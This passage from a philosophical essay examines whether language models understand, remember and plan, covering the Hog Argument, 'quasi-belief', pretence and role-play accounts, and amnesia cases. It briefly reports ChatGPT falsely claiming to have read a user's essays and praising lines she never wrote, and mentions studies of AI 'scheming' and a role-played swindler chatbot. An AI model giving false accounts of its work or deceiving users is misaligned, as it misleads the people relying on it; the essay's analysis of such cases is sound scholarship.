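| Anything that... | also... |
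|---|---|
| understands questions in English | knows what English words mean and how their meanings combine |
| reliably and correctly answers various questions on a topic | knows things about the topic |
| knows something | believes it |
| answers questions | acts, because speech acts are actions |
| acts | has intentions that guide its actions |
| has intentions | has the goal of carrying them out |
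| can choose actions to reach goals and answers to suit questions | can reason about what to do and what is true |

Although the links are worded to cover "anything", Cappelen and Dever offer them as strong evidence, not as definitions. They compare the inference to concluding that Jones is a killer after finding him beside a corpse with a knife in his hand. He could be innocent, but that bare possibility gives us no reason to think he is. In the same way, they say, Searle's room and Block's machine show at most that good answers could be misleading evidence of a mind. A sceptic has to identify a specific feature that those imaginary systems lack, then show that minds need it and that ChatGPT lacks it too.

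The best reply is that evidence can be strong in one setting and weak in another. Smoke is good evidence of fire in a forest, but not on a theatre stage, where it usually comes from a machine. Nearly everything that has ever answered our questions in ordinary language was a person, so our evidence that answering, knowing and intending go together comes almost entirely from people. We want to find out how far they also go together in a system built to predict text.

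The argument also depends on what "answers" means. A pocket calculator reliably gives correct answers to arithmetic questions, but hardly anyone thinks it performs speech acts. Cappelen and Dever can say that the calculator doesn't answer in the relevant sense. But then that sense already includes something mental, and premise 1 claims much more than a user can see on the screen.

Uncertainty also builds up along the chain, which takes four steps to go from answering to action, intention, goals and finally reasoning. If each step holds in 95% of the cases in which the earlier ones held, all four hold in 0.95^4 ≈ 81% of cases. At 80% per step, the figure is 0.8^4 ≈ 41%, so the conclusion can be less likely than not even when each step is quite reliable. These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the steps for models.

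### The reductionist, the humanist and the atomist

Cappelen and Dever expect three kinds of opponent. One, the reductionist, rejects premise 1 and says that models don't understand or answer anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that everyday observation of what ChatGPT does is a better starting point than any theory of mind or description of its computations, and that people are very good at detecting minds.

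The humanist accepts the links but thinks models are too unlike people to have knowledge or plans. Cappelen and Dever call the resulting debate a "game of lacks" and discuss eight things that models supposedly lack, including a body, the concept of truth and the capacity for pleasure. They don't claim that models are exactly like us. ChatGPT presumably never feels hungry, but nobody would doubt that a person with a rare condition that prevented hunger had a mind.

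The atomist agrees that models understand and answer questions but denies that anything further follows. In Cappelen and Dever's example, Adam asks Claude for the capital of Spain, and Claude says Madrid. Adam accepts that Claude has answered but denies that it knows. Cappelen and Dever object that we test students to find out what they know, and that we go back to a friend for film advice because the friend knew who directed *Pierrot le Fou*. If Adam rejects this method for everyone, he can hardly learn what other people know. If he rejects it only for Claude, he needs to give a reason. He also has no explanation for why Claude keeps getting such questions right.

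This is a good objection to Adam, but someone can reject the package without agreeing with him. She can accept that a model knows the capital of Spain, because that explains its reliable answers, and still ask for separate evidence that it has intentions. Knowledge of geography helps to predict what the model will say about Portugal. But a claim about intention, in Bratman's sense, predicts whether an agent will stick to a decision next week, and correct answers about capitals are hardly evidence for that.

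### Running the links backwards

A link from answering to intention can also lead a sceptic from "no intentions" to "no answers". Let A mean that a model really answers questions and I that it has intentions, and suppose that 95% of things that answer have intentions. Then

P(I) ≥ P(A and I) = 0.95 × P(A).

Someone who is 90% confident that the model answers questions must be at least 85.5% confident that it has intentions. But someone who starts only 20% confident that it has intentions can be at most 0.2/0.95 ≈ 21% confident that it answers questions. Both accept the same link, so they can't use it to decide which starting point to give up.

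Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs mean nothing, because words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and models lack them. They contrast a model with Sita, who is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita interprets the question, recalls which train goes there, and answers because she wants to pass this on. They say a model only calculates which token is likely to come next, and that if it has beliefs at all, they are about how tokens are distributed. The studies of features and planned rhymes are evidence that this description is too simple, but they don't show that a model intends to tell anyone anything.

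In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić argue that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings because of the conventions of English, whether or not the chatbot has a mind. Their main example is a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT hadn't retrieved the essays, but it assured her that it was reading "every word" and praised lines that she hadn't written. We can call its assurance false only because the words have their normal meaning, so this is a case of meaning without the knowledge that the words express. It shows that a sceptic can reject the Hog Argument without saying that everything a chatbot writes is meaningless. It isn't a counterexample to Cappelen and Dever's link from answers to knowledge, because that link requires reliable and correct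 answers.

### Capacities that come apart in patients, children and animals

None of Cappelen and Dever's seven links leads to remembering, although they leave the list open to additions. Brain injuries show why a link from knowledge to recollection would be unreliable.

In 1953 a surgeon treated the epilepsy of Henry Molaison, known in the literature as H.M., by removing parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards Molaison could form hardly any lasting memories of events, but he could still hold a conversation. The psychologist Brenda Milner once asked him to remember the number 584. He remembered it for 15 minutes by doing sums with the digits. A minute or so after he stopped, he no longer remembered the number, the sums or that she had given him a number. He had understood the request, worked out a method and stuck to it as long as he paid attention to it.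 He also learned to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, improving over three days though he never remembered having tried it before.

A motorcycle accident in 1981 left K.C., a Canadian whom Endel Tulving studied, unable to recollect any event from his life. He still knew many facts, including where his family's summer cottage was, and he could play chess. When Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, he couldn't say, and described his mind as blank. Yet Donna Kwan and colleagues (2012) found that he weighed smaller, earlier sums of money against larger, later ones much as other people do. So K.C. kept some abilities used in planning, such as looking ahead in chess and taking the future into account when choosing, but lost the ability to imagine his own future.

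Understanding can develop, as well as survive, with very little memory for events. A defender of the package might deny this, saying that both men had learned to speak, reason and plan before their injuries and that nobody could acquire these abilities without normal memory. But Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1997) described three young people whose hippocampal damage dated from birth or childhood. They remembered daily events very poorly but attended mainstream schools, and their language and factual knowledge were low average to average.

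These cases refute the claim that understanding, remembering and planning must all be present or all be absent. They also weaken any argument that a language model can't understand a question because it won't remember the conversation tomorrow. They don't refute Davidson, since all the patients had rich networks of beliefs, or the Hog Argument as Cappelen and Dever state it, since H.M. answered questions, knew things and acted intentionally.

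Young children acquire these capacities at different times. Thomas Suddendorf and colleagues (2011) showed children a box that only a particular shape of key would open, then took them to another room. Fifteen minutes later, the children could choose one of several objects to take back with them. Four-year-olds chose the right key more often than chance, but three-year-olds did so only when there was no delay. The three-year-olds therefore understood the task, but the experiment doesn't show whether they forgot the problem during the delay or failed to prepare for it.

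The capacities also occur separately in animals. Scrub jays can remember what they hid and where without understanding any language. Some crows drop stones into a tube of water to raise floating food, but only some of those can use the same principle in a new set-up. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Unmasking the Fake Minds of Large Language Models*, the philosopher Jacob Browning accepts that such competences are separable and that models understand in a loose sense. But he thinks that full understanding requires several conditions, including a grasp of logic, a grasp of objects and causes, and a unified self, and that anything that uses language as well as people do should meet them all. Cappelen and Dever also expect fluent language to come with the rest of a human mind, but they conclude that ChatGPT has the rest, while Browning concludes that it lacks full understanding because the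 rest is missing.

### One line for a mind, or one for each capacity

The claims "either it has a mind or it doesn't" and "either it understands or it doesn't" do not imply each other. If Harnad is right, there is a sharp line between things that can feel and things that can't, but those that can feel may understand more or less. Having a mind could also be a matter of degree even if each mental capacity were all-or-nothing. If there were ten such capacities, a system with seven of them would have more of a mind than one with three.

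If understanding, remembering and planning all require a mind, a proof that language models have no mind would show that they don't do any of the three. Proving that they have a mind wouldn't settle any of the three questions, since the amnesic patient K.C. had a mind but couldn't recollect anything he had done.

As with an open door, a single capacity can have both a sharp line and degrees. If d is how much of the capacity a system has and t is the minimum that counts, then

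the system has the capacity if and only if d ≥ t.

The theory test for car drivers in Britain has 50 questions and a pass mark of 43. A candidate who scores 42 fails, while candidates who score 43 and 50 both pass, although the one who scores 50 knows the rules better. The examiners chose 43 and could have chosen 42. Searle and Harnad, by contrast, each claim to have found a minimum that doesn't depend on our choice.

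*Deflating Deflationism*, by Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street, proposes a separate minimum, or "lower bound", for each kind of mental state. They think the minimum for belief may be fairly low, for example an internal state that has the right content and plays the right part in producing behaviour. They expect a much higher minimum for consciousness, moral agency and rational deliberation, which seem to need many closely integrated abilities. They admit that the undemanding accounts of belief could be false, and claim only that if a model satisfies a plausible one, we may attribute beliefs to it as long as we make clear that we are using the word in that sense. Planning could fall on either side of this division. Preparing for a rhyme takes little more than a representation that shapes the words leading up to the rhyme, but settling on a plan and reconsidering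 it only for good reason looks much more like rational deliberation.

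## What "as if", "quasi-" and similar qualifiers mean

People who think a model can meet a modest standard for belief often want speakers to make clear that they are using the word in that modest sense. In everyday talk, speakers do this by saying that a model "seems to" understand, behaves "as if" it remembered or "quasi-believes" something, or by putting "plans" in quotation marks. But the same qualifier can mean several different things.

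### Five jobs for a qualifier

Suppose a lawyer asks a model to check a contract, then says, "It's as if it understood every clause." She may be denying that the model understood, leaving the question open, using a figure of speech, playing along with a game or using a term she has defined. Each sentence below spells out one of these uses.

| Job | Model sentence | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|---|
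| **Deny the capacity** | "The model only seems to understand the contract" | It answers like someone who understands the contract, but doesn't understand it | It does understand the contract, or its answers are hopeless |
| **Suspend judgement** | "The model behaves as if it understood the contract, whether or not it does" | It answers like someone who understands the contract | Its answers are hopeless |
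| **Mark a metaphor** | "The model chewed on the contract for ten minutes, so to speak" | It worked on the contract for ten minutes | It answered at once |
| **Signal pretence** | "In our story, the model is a pirate who remembers burying the gold" | In the story, the pirate remembers | In the story, the pirate has forgotten |
| **Introduce a technical sense** | "The model has 'memorised' this passage, meaning that it continues it exactly at least 0.1% of the time" | The probability is 0.1% or more | The probability is lower |

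Denial and suspended judgement are the easiest to confuse. Let B mean that the model behaves like someone who understands the contract, and U that it understands it. To suspend judgement is to assert only B, while to deny the capacity is to assert B and not-U. Suppose the lawyer is 95% sure of B and thinks that, given B, the model is as likely to understand as not. Then

P(B and not-U) = P(B) × P(not-U | B) = 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.48.

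She should be 95% confident that the model behaves as if it understood, but only 48% confident that it *only* seems to understand. The second claim is stronger, even though it sounds cautious, because it also denies that the model understands.

Some writers explain what they mean by such a qualifier. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, writes that models "seem" to hold conversations, give advice and pass exams, and immediately adds that whether they really do so is the topic of the chapter. When a writer gives no such explanation, a reader can ask what the writer would say if the model turned out to understand. A writer who had denied that it understands would have to admit a mistake, but one who had suspended judgement would not.

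Some follow-up questions make sense for a pretence but not for a metaphor. We can ask where the pirate buried the gold, and the story may include the answer, but it makes no sense to ask whether a model that "chewed on" a contract also swallowed it. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) explains how pretence can make an alarming statement harmless. "LaMDA is in pain", about an earlier Google chatbot, is acceptable if it is short for "within the LaMDA dialogue agent fiction, LaMDA is in pain".

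The computer scientist Murray Shanahan uses "not literally" in a way that the table leaves out. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that "LLMs do not literally have beliefs" is shorthand for saying that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for a model, even where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. For example, if we ask a friend whether a pot across the room is full of water, she can go and look, and then change her answer. A text-only chatbot can't, so anyone who hears that it "believes" the pot is full may expect too much of it. Shanahan thinks the need for such caveats lessens gradually as developers add images, tools and finally a robot body. By that standard, today's assistants, many of which accept images and search the web, need fewer caveats than the chatbots of 2023.

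### Searle's thirsty lawn

Philosophers call the aboutness of thoughts and words "intentionality". Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), distinguishes three ways of talking about it, using these sentences:

1. I am thirsty.
2. My lawn is thirsty.
3. In French, "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

The first sentence literally attributes a mental state, a desire to drink, whose intentionality Searle calls *intrinsic*. The second is a metaphor for the lawn's need for water. Searle calls this *as-if* intentionality, which is not a kind of intentionality. The third is literally true, like the first, but the French sentence has its meaning only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*.

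A saved note that reads "allergic to nuts" is therefore really about nuts, because people use those words for nuts. It doesn't follow that the product storing the note remembers anything. Searle would treat the claim that it remembers like the claim that a lawn is thirsty.

Searle thinks we need the distinction because we can describe anything in as-if terms. Everything obeys the laws of nature and so behaves with some regularity, and we can describe any regularity as following a rule or pursuing a goal. Water running downhill, for example, behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom and were looking for the easiest way round each rock. Water would therefore have a mind if behaving as if it had one were enough.

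Dennett rejects the distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality, but he can exclude water for the same reason as thermometers, since the slope and gravity already explain where it goes. It is also false that water behaves as if it wanted to reach the valley, once we consider more of its behaviour. Water that runs into a hollow stays there even if a climb of ten centimetres would let it continue, whereas a hiker who wanted to reach the valley would climb out. So as-if statements are easy to satisfy only when they cover very little behaviour. "The model behaves as if it remembered my nut allergy" covers recipes, restaurant tips and shopping lists, and a single suggestion of walnut cake would count against it. Searle can accept this and still say that the model has only as-if intentionality, but then he is relying on the Chinese room, because the example of water doesn't support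 that conclusion.

### Chalmers's quasi-beliefs

Chalmers describes the models we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He takes the definition from interpretationism. Let I(S, p) mean that S's behaviour is interpretable, on an appropriate scheme, as showing the belief that p. Then:

- Interpretationism: S *believes* that p if and only if I(S, p).
- Quasi-interpretivism: S *quasi-believes* that p if and only if I(S, p).

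Interpretationism is a theory of belief, and it could be wrong. Someone who thinks that Block's machine, which talks using a table of conversations, has no beliefs can use it as a counterexample, since it talks exactly like a believer. Quasi-interpretivism stipulates how to use a new word, so Block's machine can't refute it and just counts as having quasi-beliefs. A stipulation can be useless but not false, although statements that use the new word can be false. For example, if a model always gives Madrid as the capital of Spain, it is false that the model quasi-believes the capital is Seville.

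The word is useful when a dispute about real belief would get in the way. A programmer may need to know whether a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux or for Windows, because that affects which libraries it will use. Two programmers can find this out even if they disagree about whether a machine can believe anything. Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires can also together help explain what a model does. If a model quasi-desires to be helpful and quasi-believes that a certain solution would help most, Chalmers expects it to give that solution, other things being equal.

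Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". We can interpret a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat, such as a Roomba, as believing that the flat has a certain shape and wanting to cover it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, would then quasi-desire to know more about its users, and that the concept misses what makes current models so different from ELIZA. ELIZA is a doubtful example, because someone who wanted to know more about you would use your answers, and ELIZA hardly did. But the Roomba is enough to support the complaint. We learn very little from "it has quasi-beliefs" unless we also know how many it has, what they are about and how stable they are.

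Congdon also points out that an instruction to play a villain can instantly reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, which makes them look like predictions tied to one context. Chalmers answers worries about unstable behaviour by arguing that interpretation needs only a core of consistency. This answer is more convincing for facts than for values. A model playing a villain will usually still treat Madrid as the capital of Spain, but it may no longer behave as if it wanted to help.

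A critic may also object that if "belief" needs a "quasi-", so does "behaviour", and quasi-behaviour will then need its own definition. People normally use "behaviour" for what humans and animals do, and "the model answered, apologised and tried again" already describes an agent. We can stop this regress by describing the behaviour without mental words, reporting only which text the system produced after which input. Nobody disputes such reports. But the definition then depends heavily on the words "interpretable" and "appropriate", because any text fits countless interpretations, including one on which "Madrid" means Oslo. Usually one interpretation is obvious, as when a program that plays Atari games keeps raising its score. When a model agrees with a user's mistake, though, we can't say what it quasi-believes until we have chosen how to interpret its output.

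*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats quasi-beliefs as a starting point and gives a reason for looking further that applies especially to language models. These models learned from text by people with beliefs and pains, so imitation is a rival explanation of their behaviour, whereas nobody supposes that an animal behaving as if it were in pain learned to do so by imitating creatures in pain. The strength of this rival explanation depends on what the imitation requires. For example, a child who copies a pianist's music on a real piano has learned to play, unlike one who copies only the gestures.

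Writers who use "quasi-" to suspend judgement can easily slip into using it to deny, as in "Models don't have beliefs, they have quasi-beliefs." The definition doesn't imply that models lack beliefs. People are interpretable as having beliefs too, so everyone who believes that Paris is in France also quasi-believes it.

### Who is pretending

Two accounts explain talk about models in terms of pretence, but they disagree about who pretends. Fintan Mallory argues that the user does, whereas Shanahan and two colleagues argue that the model plays a role and that the user may be completely fooled.

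Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from the claim that chatbots' outputs have no literal meaning, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye have since defended. Yet people learn from these outputs, as when someone asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou". To explain this, Mallory uses Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which real objects serve as props that determine what players are to imagine. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience is to imagine a dagger, even though the farmer who grew the banana didn't intend that. Similarly, when a chatbot outputs a sentence, the user is to imagine that a character has said something.

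Some games of make-believe convey facts. If we say that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, listeners who imagine a boot will learn where the town is. On Mallory's view, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, because Siri doesn't say anything. But listeners know that the question is when the film starts, so they can ignore the pretence about Siri and still learn the time.

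Mallory argues that the main alternative is to regard users as deluded. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with the program she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as delusional thinking. Mallory replies that if she had really taken ELIZA for an intelligent being, she would have thought she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. But she may have been neither deluded nor pretending. She could have believed, correctly, that the program responded to what she typed, and wanted privacy because what she wrote was personal, as people do when they write a diary.

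*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character defined by its prompt and the conversation so far. On this view, the character can have beliefs and aims, but the system that produces it has none of its own.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which a player asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and then has the software generate that reply again, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. "It remembers which object it chose" was then true only of the character, since the system had never chosen one. They note that a chatbot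 could record its choice in hidden text at the start of the game, in which case the statement could be true of the system as well.

The role-play account also yields testable as-if statements. Suppose a chatbot trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup says that France are the champions. If it gives the same answer every time, it behaves as if it were honestly mistaken, but if its answers vary widely, it behaves as if it were making things up. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer would mislead one buyer about the car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knew. We can tell these three patterns apart without deciding whether the system believes or intends anything.

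### Tests for loose talk

The Hog Argument begins with the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands and answers our questions. It would be undermined if people who say this didn't mean it, so Cappelen and Dever offer several tests to show that they do. The tests look for signs of loose talk, as when someone says "dinner will be served in an hour" and means roughly an hour. Cappelen and Dever apply them mainly to "understand" and "answer", and the table extends four of them to "remember" and "plan". The table's entries are judgements about what sounds natural in English, and a survey could overturn them.

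| Test | Understand | Remember | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do speakers retract when someone asks "Really?"** | Often not: "Yes, it saw what was wrong with my code" | Sometimes: "Well, it had a saved note" | Not about an itinerary, but perhaps about "it's planning to surprise me" |
| **What do "roughly" and "exactly" modify?** | How much it understood | How accurate the memory is | How detailed the plan is |
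| **Can a person and a model share the verb?** | "Simon and Claude both understood the question" sounds fine | "Simon and Claude both remembered my allergy" sounds fine | "Simon and Claude both planned a route" sounds fine, but "both plan to write to me on Friday" is odder |
| **Is there a precise version?** | None that people agree on | "The software inserted a saved note into the prompt" | "It wrote a list of steps and followed it" |

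Retraction is the most informative of these tests. In Cappelen and Dever's examples, someone who says that the refrigerator is angry readily takes it back, admitting that the ice machine is broken and that refrigerators don't get angry. Someone who says that ChatGPT explained how to get from Heathrow to central London stands by it and adds that it gave several options. But these conversations are invented, and someone who asks "Did it really find the error?" may be asking whether there was an error. People who thought that the sun went round the earth would also have refused to retract their claim, so refusing is a sign that the speaker is sincere rather than that the claim is true.

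The test with "roughly" can rule out loose talk but not metaphor. "Claude roughly answered my question" can only mean that the answer was a little off the point. If "answered" were loose, the sentence could also mean that Claude did something close to answering. The same is true of the three verbs in the table. But "the sun is roughly smiling" doesn't mean that the sun is doing something close to smiling either, even though "smiling" is a metaphor there.

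Cappelen and Dever argue that if one person says "Simon answered our question" and another adds "So did Claude", then "answered" should mean the same in both cases, and that nobody would be speaking loosely about Simon. This shows that the verb has a meaning that covers both, but that meaning may be minimal. "The guard and the fence both kept the burglars out" is literally true, though only the guard was trying to. Similarly, "both remembered my allergy" might mean only that both retained the information and used it.

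Loose talk usually has a precise version, such as "in 57 minutes" for "in an hour". Cappelen and Dever say that nobody ever gives one for "Claude answered". But Shanahan gives one for a similar remark, that ChatGPT "knows" someone is a computer scientist. Precisely stated, its weights predispose it to output a certain string after a certain prompt, though Shanahan notes that the loose remark is easier to say. Usable precise versions are easy to find for "remember" and "plan" too, but finding one doesn't show that the original statement was loose. For example, Ana would still remember a phone number even if neuroscientists could describe exactly how her brain retained it.

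Cappelen and Dever also argue that loose talk needs a measure of closeness. Ten past eight is close to eight, and a suburb is close to Austin, but we have no similar measure of what is close to answering. "France is hexagonal" is loose talk without an obvious measure either, though, so the lack of one isn't decisive. Finally, they argue that people experience models as understanding them, and don't just talk as if they did. That may be true, but an experience can outlast the belief, as when two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

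### Tests for pretence

Cappelen and Dever think the make-believe account is even less plausible. People normally know when they are pretending, and users who say that Claude answered deny that they are pretending. Pretending also takes effort, so a children's tea party ends after a while, whereas people go on treating Claude as a conversation partner indefinitely. Finally, pretenders can change the rules. If a stick that serves as a sword breaks, the children can decide whether the sword has broken too, but users of Claude never decide that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" was a question about Hitchcock films.

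In fact, people can stop using these words. An engineer may say that a model misunderstood a request, then look at the prompt and talk only about tokens for the next hour. It is probably easier to stop saying "remember" and "plan" than "understand", because a user can open the saved notes or the file with the steps, but there is no file of what the model understood. Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that companies design companion apps to make users forget any ironic distance, so a user who wants to treat the app as fiction has to keep resisting that design. Shevlin adds that some users may not know whether they mean their attributions seriously. If so, their answers to "Really?" aren't very reliable evidence either way.

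The test of freedom gives the same result for all three verbs. We can't just decide that a model understood the contract if its summary confuses the buyer with the seller, that it remembered the allergy if its recipe contains walnuts, or that it planned a workable route if the bridge is closed. Cappelen and Dever would expect this, since on their view we are describing facts. Mallory would expect it too, because a game that people play to gain information has to keep its rules fixed. For example, people who picture Italy as a boot in order to find Crotone can't choose to put the town on the heel. The test works well against the idea that we treat models as children treat brooms in pretend play, but Mallory doesn't hold that idea.

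Mallory extends the account to pocket calculators, whose users treat marks on a screen as answers to their questions. This example makes it more plausible that make-believe can be effortless and last for years, but it also obscures what the make-believe consists of. If people can pretend without effort, without noticing and without any choice about the rules, their pretence looks much like ordinary trust in an instrument.

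Cappelen and Dever object more specifically that nothing seems to serve as a prop for understanding, although a user's typed question can serve as a prop for asking and the output as a prop for answering. Users also don't act as though Claude might have been to Madrid when it recommends places to visit there, as they might if they were pretending that it was a person like themselves. Mallory could answer that a fitting reply is itself the prop for understanding, just as a character's sensible reply in a novel leads readers to imagine that the character understood. "Remember" and "plan" cause less difficulty, since "You told me about your allergy" and a written itinerary are obvious props.

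### Whether a role needs an actor

Shevlin's main objection to the role-play account is that a role needs someone to play it. An improvised character sounds distressed because a real actor intends it to. We can predict what characters in novels and plays will do because authors and actors with real minds worked it out. If a model has no mental states, it is unclear why treating it as a character lets us predict it so well. Cappelen and Dever similarly argue that to play someone who answers questions, Claude would need a plan to play that role and beliefs about what such a person would say, which would take a richer mind than simply answering.

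*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) uses the same comparison to criticise studies of "scheming" by AI models. An actor who plays a gangster on stage needn't want to hurt anyone, and the performance doesn't predict what the actor will do elsewhere. This is a good reason not to infer a model's aims from one invented scenario. But the comparison relies on the actor having beliefs and desires offstage, so it doesn't support the view that a model has none.

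Defenders of the role-play view do best to drop the comparison between the model and an actor. Shanahan and colleagues already call the comparison imperfect and describe the underlying system as a simulator without goals. A weather simulation, similarly, produces a storm without intending one. On this view, we can predict the characters because the training text came from people who had beliefs and aims, and training favoured weights that continue such text plausibly. Shevlin compares this reply to the Surrealists' game of exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a drawing or story after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result often makes sense although nobody planned the whole.

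Shevlin thinks this fits base models, which drift from one voice to another. He finds it less convincing for assistants, which keep a stable personality, take in new information, use tools and cooperate with other agents. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, and they conceded that further training might blur the distinction between simulator and character. A defender of the view can add that the people who do this training also have aims, which would explain the stable personality.

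That still leaves open how a model handles a request unlike any in its training. To do so, it must have internal states that carry information and combine in useful ways, such as the record of the Othello board or the features for "rabbit". Defenders of role-play can call these states the machinery of a simulation. Functionalists can reply that a state which does everything a belief does is a belief, whoever has it. A comment on the blog pauldfr suggests that people talk of role-play because they look for a single set of beliefs and desires behind all of a model's conversations, when they should attribute them to a separate agent in each conversation. That would answer Shevlin's objection, since no actor would be needed. But the character would then really have the beliefs, so calling them mere role-play would be wrong.

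Role-play explains some attributions much better than others. During Anthropic's shop experiment, the model announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It had no body, so it is natural to say that it was playing a human shopkeeper. Actors can also play someone in agony without feeling any pain. But an actor who has to add 36 and 59 on stage, with no script, and says 95 has really done the sum. Similarly, a model that plays a travel agent and works out a route that avoids the closed bridge has found a route. If it correctly recalls in that role what the user said on Monday, it must have got that information from somewhere. Shanahan and colleagues make the same point about actions. If a chatbot with access to email plays a swindler and a user sends it real money, the user really loses that money.

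## Whether one qualifier can apply to all three capacities

A user might write that a chatbot "understands" her questions, but leave out the quotation marks when she writes that it remembers her allergy and planned her holiday. A critic could call this inconsistent, since the same model did all three.

### The consistency argument

The critic's argument runs:

1. The speaker qualifies "understands" because the model lacks something.
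2. The model lacks the same thing when it remembers or plans.
3. So the speaker must qualify all three verbs or none.

Premise 2 is often true, but the conclusion needs a further premise, that understanding, remembering and planning all require what the model lacks. A broken leg is a reason to deny that someone can run, but not that he can sing. Similarly, a speaker has a reason to qualify a verb if the model lacks something the verb requires in the sense she has in mind. If the model lacks something that "understand" requires, she must also qualify "remember" and "plan" on that ground only if they require it too.

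The table lists five common reasons for using a qualifier and shows where each applies. It includes "calculate" and "store" because hardly anyone qualifies them when talking about machines.

| Reason | Understand | Remember | Plan | Calculate | Store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No experience** | If understanding has to be felt | For recollecting an event, on many accounts, but not for knowing a fact | Only if all thought requires consciousness | No | No |
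| **No contact with the world** | For words about physical things, but less for "shorten this paragraph" | For events outside the conversation, but not for what the user typed | For a route through a real city, but not for Blocksworld | No | No |
| **A mechanism unlike ours** | Only in senses that require a particular mechanism | Same | Same | No | No |
| **No lasting record** | No | Yes, once the text is out of reach | For a plan that has to last, but not for a rhyme | No, once the answer is out | Yes |
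| **Mere usefulness for prediction** | Yes | Yes, until someone finds the record | Yes, until someone tests the plan | Yes, until someone rules out a table of answers | Yes, until someone finds the file |

Whether a lack of experience is a reason to qualify all three verbs depends on one's theory of mind. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes that Searle makes consciousness a condition of genuine intentionality, so someone who agrees with him and thinks models have no experience should qualify "understand", "remember" and "plan" alike. Someone who disagrees with him can hold that recollecting a party requires experience but planning a route to it does not.

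People can also have reasons unrelated to experience for denying that models understand. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) takes no position on consciousness, but argues that the statistics of language are not enough for understanding because words get their meaning from their relation to theory-like concepts. Someone who qualifies "understands" for this reason has no similar reason to qualify "remembers my allergy", since a system can store a fact without having a theory about it.

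The lack of a lasting record is mainly a reason to qualify "remember". The amnesic patient H.M. understood questions that he would soon forget, so forgetting a conversation is no reason to qualify the claim that a model understood it.

The only reason for quotation marks that applies to "understand", "remember" and "plan" alike is that the attribution is merely useful for prediction, but that reason also applies to "calculate". Someone who sees only a calculator's answers can't tell whether it computes them or looks them up. The same reason would also require quotation marks when we say that a person understands. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models* that we attribute understanding to one another because it lets us predict behaviour without knowing the complicated processes underneath.

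"All or none" is therefore too strong, but the argument does support a weaker rule. Anyone who qualifies one verb should be able to say what is missing and should check whether the other verbs need the same qualifier.

### How "memory" and "planner" became technical terms

Few people apply even this weaker rule, partly because the words have different histories. "Memory" has been the name of a computer part since the 1940s. Von Neumann (1945) wrote in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* that a device for long calculations "must have a considerable memory" to hold instructions, tables, starting values and partial results. A machine multiplying 47 by 36, for example, can work out 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, but it has to keep the 282 until it can add the two. He wrote that such results "must be remembered", and he compared parts of the machine to neurons. An engineer could ignore the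 comparison and still test the memory by writing a number into it and reading the number back.

The technical sense of "memory" is now so well established that engineers qualify it to make distinctions within computing. "Virtual memory" lets a program use disk space as if it were part of the computer's main memory. "Virtual" distinguishes it from memory chips, not from human memory, even though the comparison between computers and brains, as Joseph Wilson shows, shaped the vocabulary of computing after the Second World War.

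The term "planner" was originally closer to psychology. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented their General Problem Solver, often called the first AI planner, as a theory of how people solve problems. The word later came to mean any program that searches for plans, as in Blocksworld. Scorpion Maidu is a planner in this sense whether or not it has a mind. Even a technical name can overstate what a program does. In *Why Conniving is Better than Planning*, from the early 1970s, Gerald Sussman and Drew McDermott proposed CONNIVER as an alternative to the programming language PLANNER, which they criticised partly because its basic commands had powerful names but only superficial power.

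"Understand" has no technical definition of this kind. Researchers call one field "natural-language understanding", but *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) argues that the field's benchmarks don't measure the general ability they are named for. Benchmark results have still led to headlines such as one announcing that a Microsoft model had outperformed humans at natural-language understanding. Someone who hears that a model understands a contract has to rely mostly on the everyday sense of the word.

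This history explains the uneven use of qualifiers but only partly justifies it. We can say that a laptop has 16 gigabytes of memory without a qualifier, because "memory" has an established technical sense. But users may take "the chatbot remembers our first conversation" to mean that the chatbot recollects the occasion, which the technical sense doesn't cover. The fact that computers have memory in the technical sense therefore doesn't justify leaving "remembers" unqualified in that sentence.

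### Calling a program UNDERSTAND

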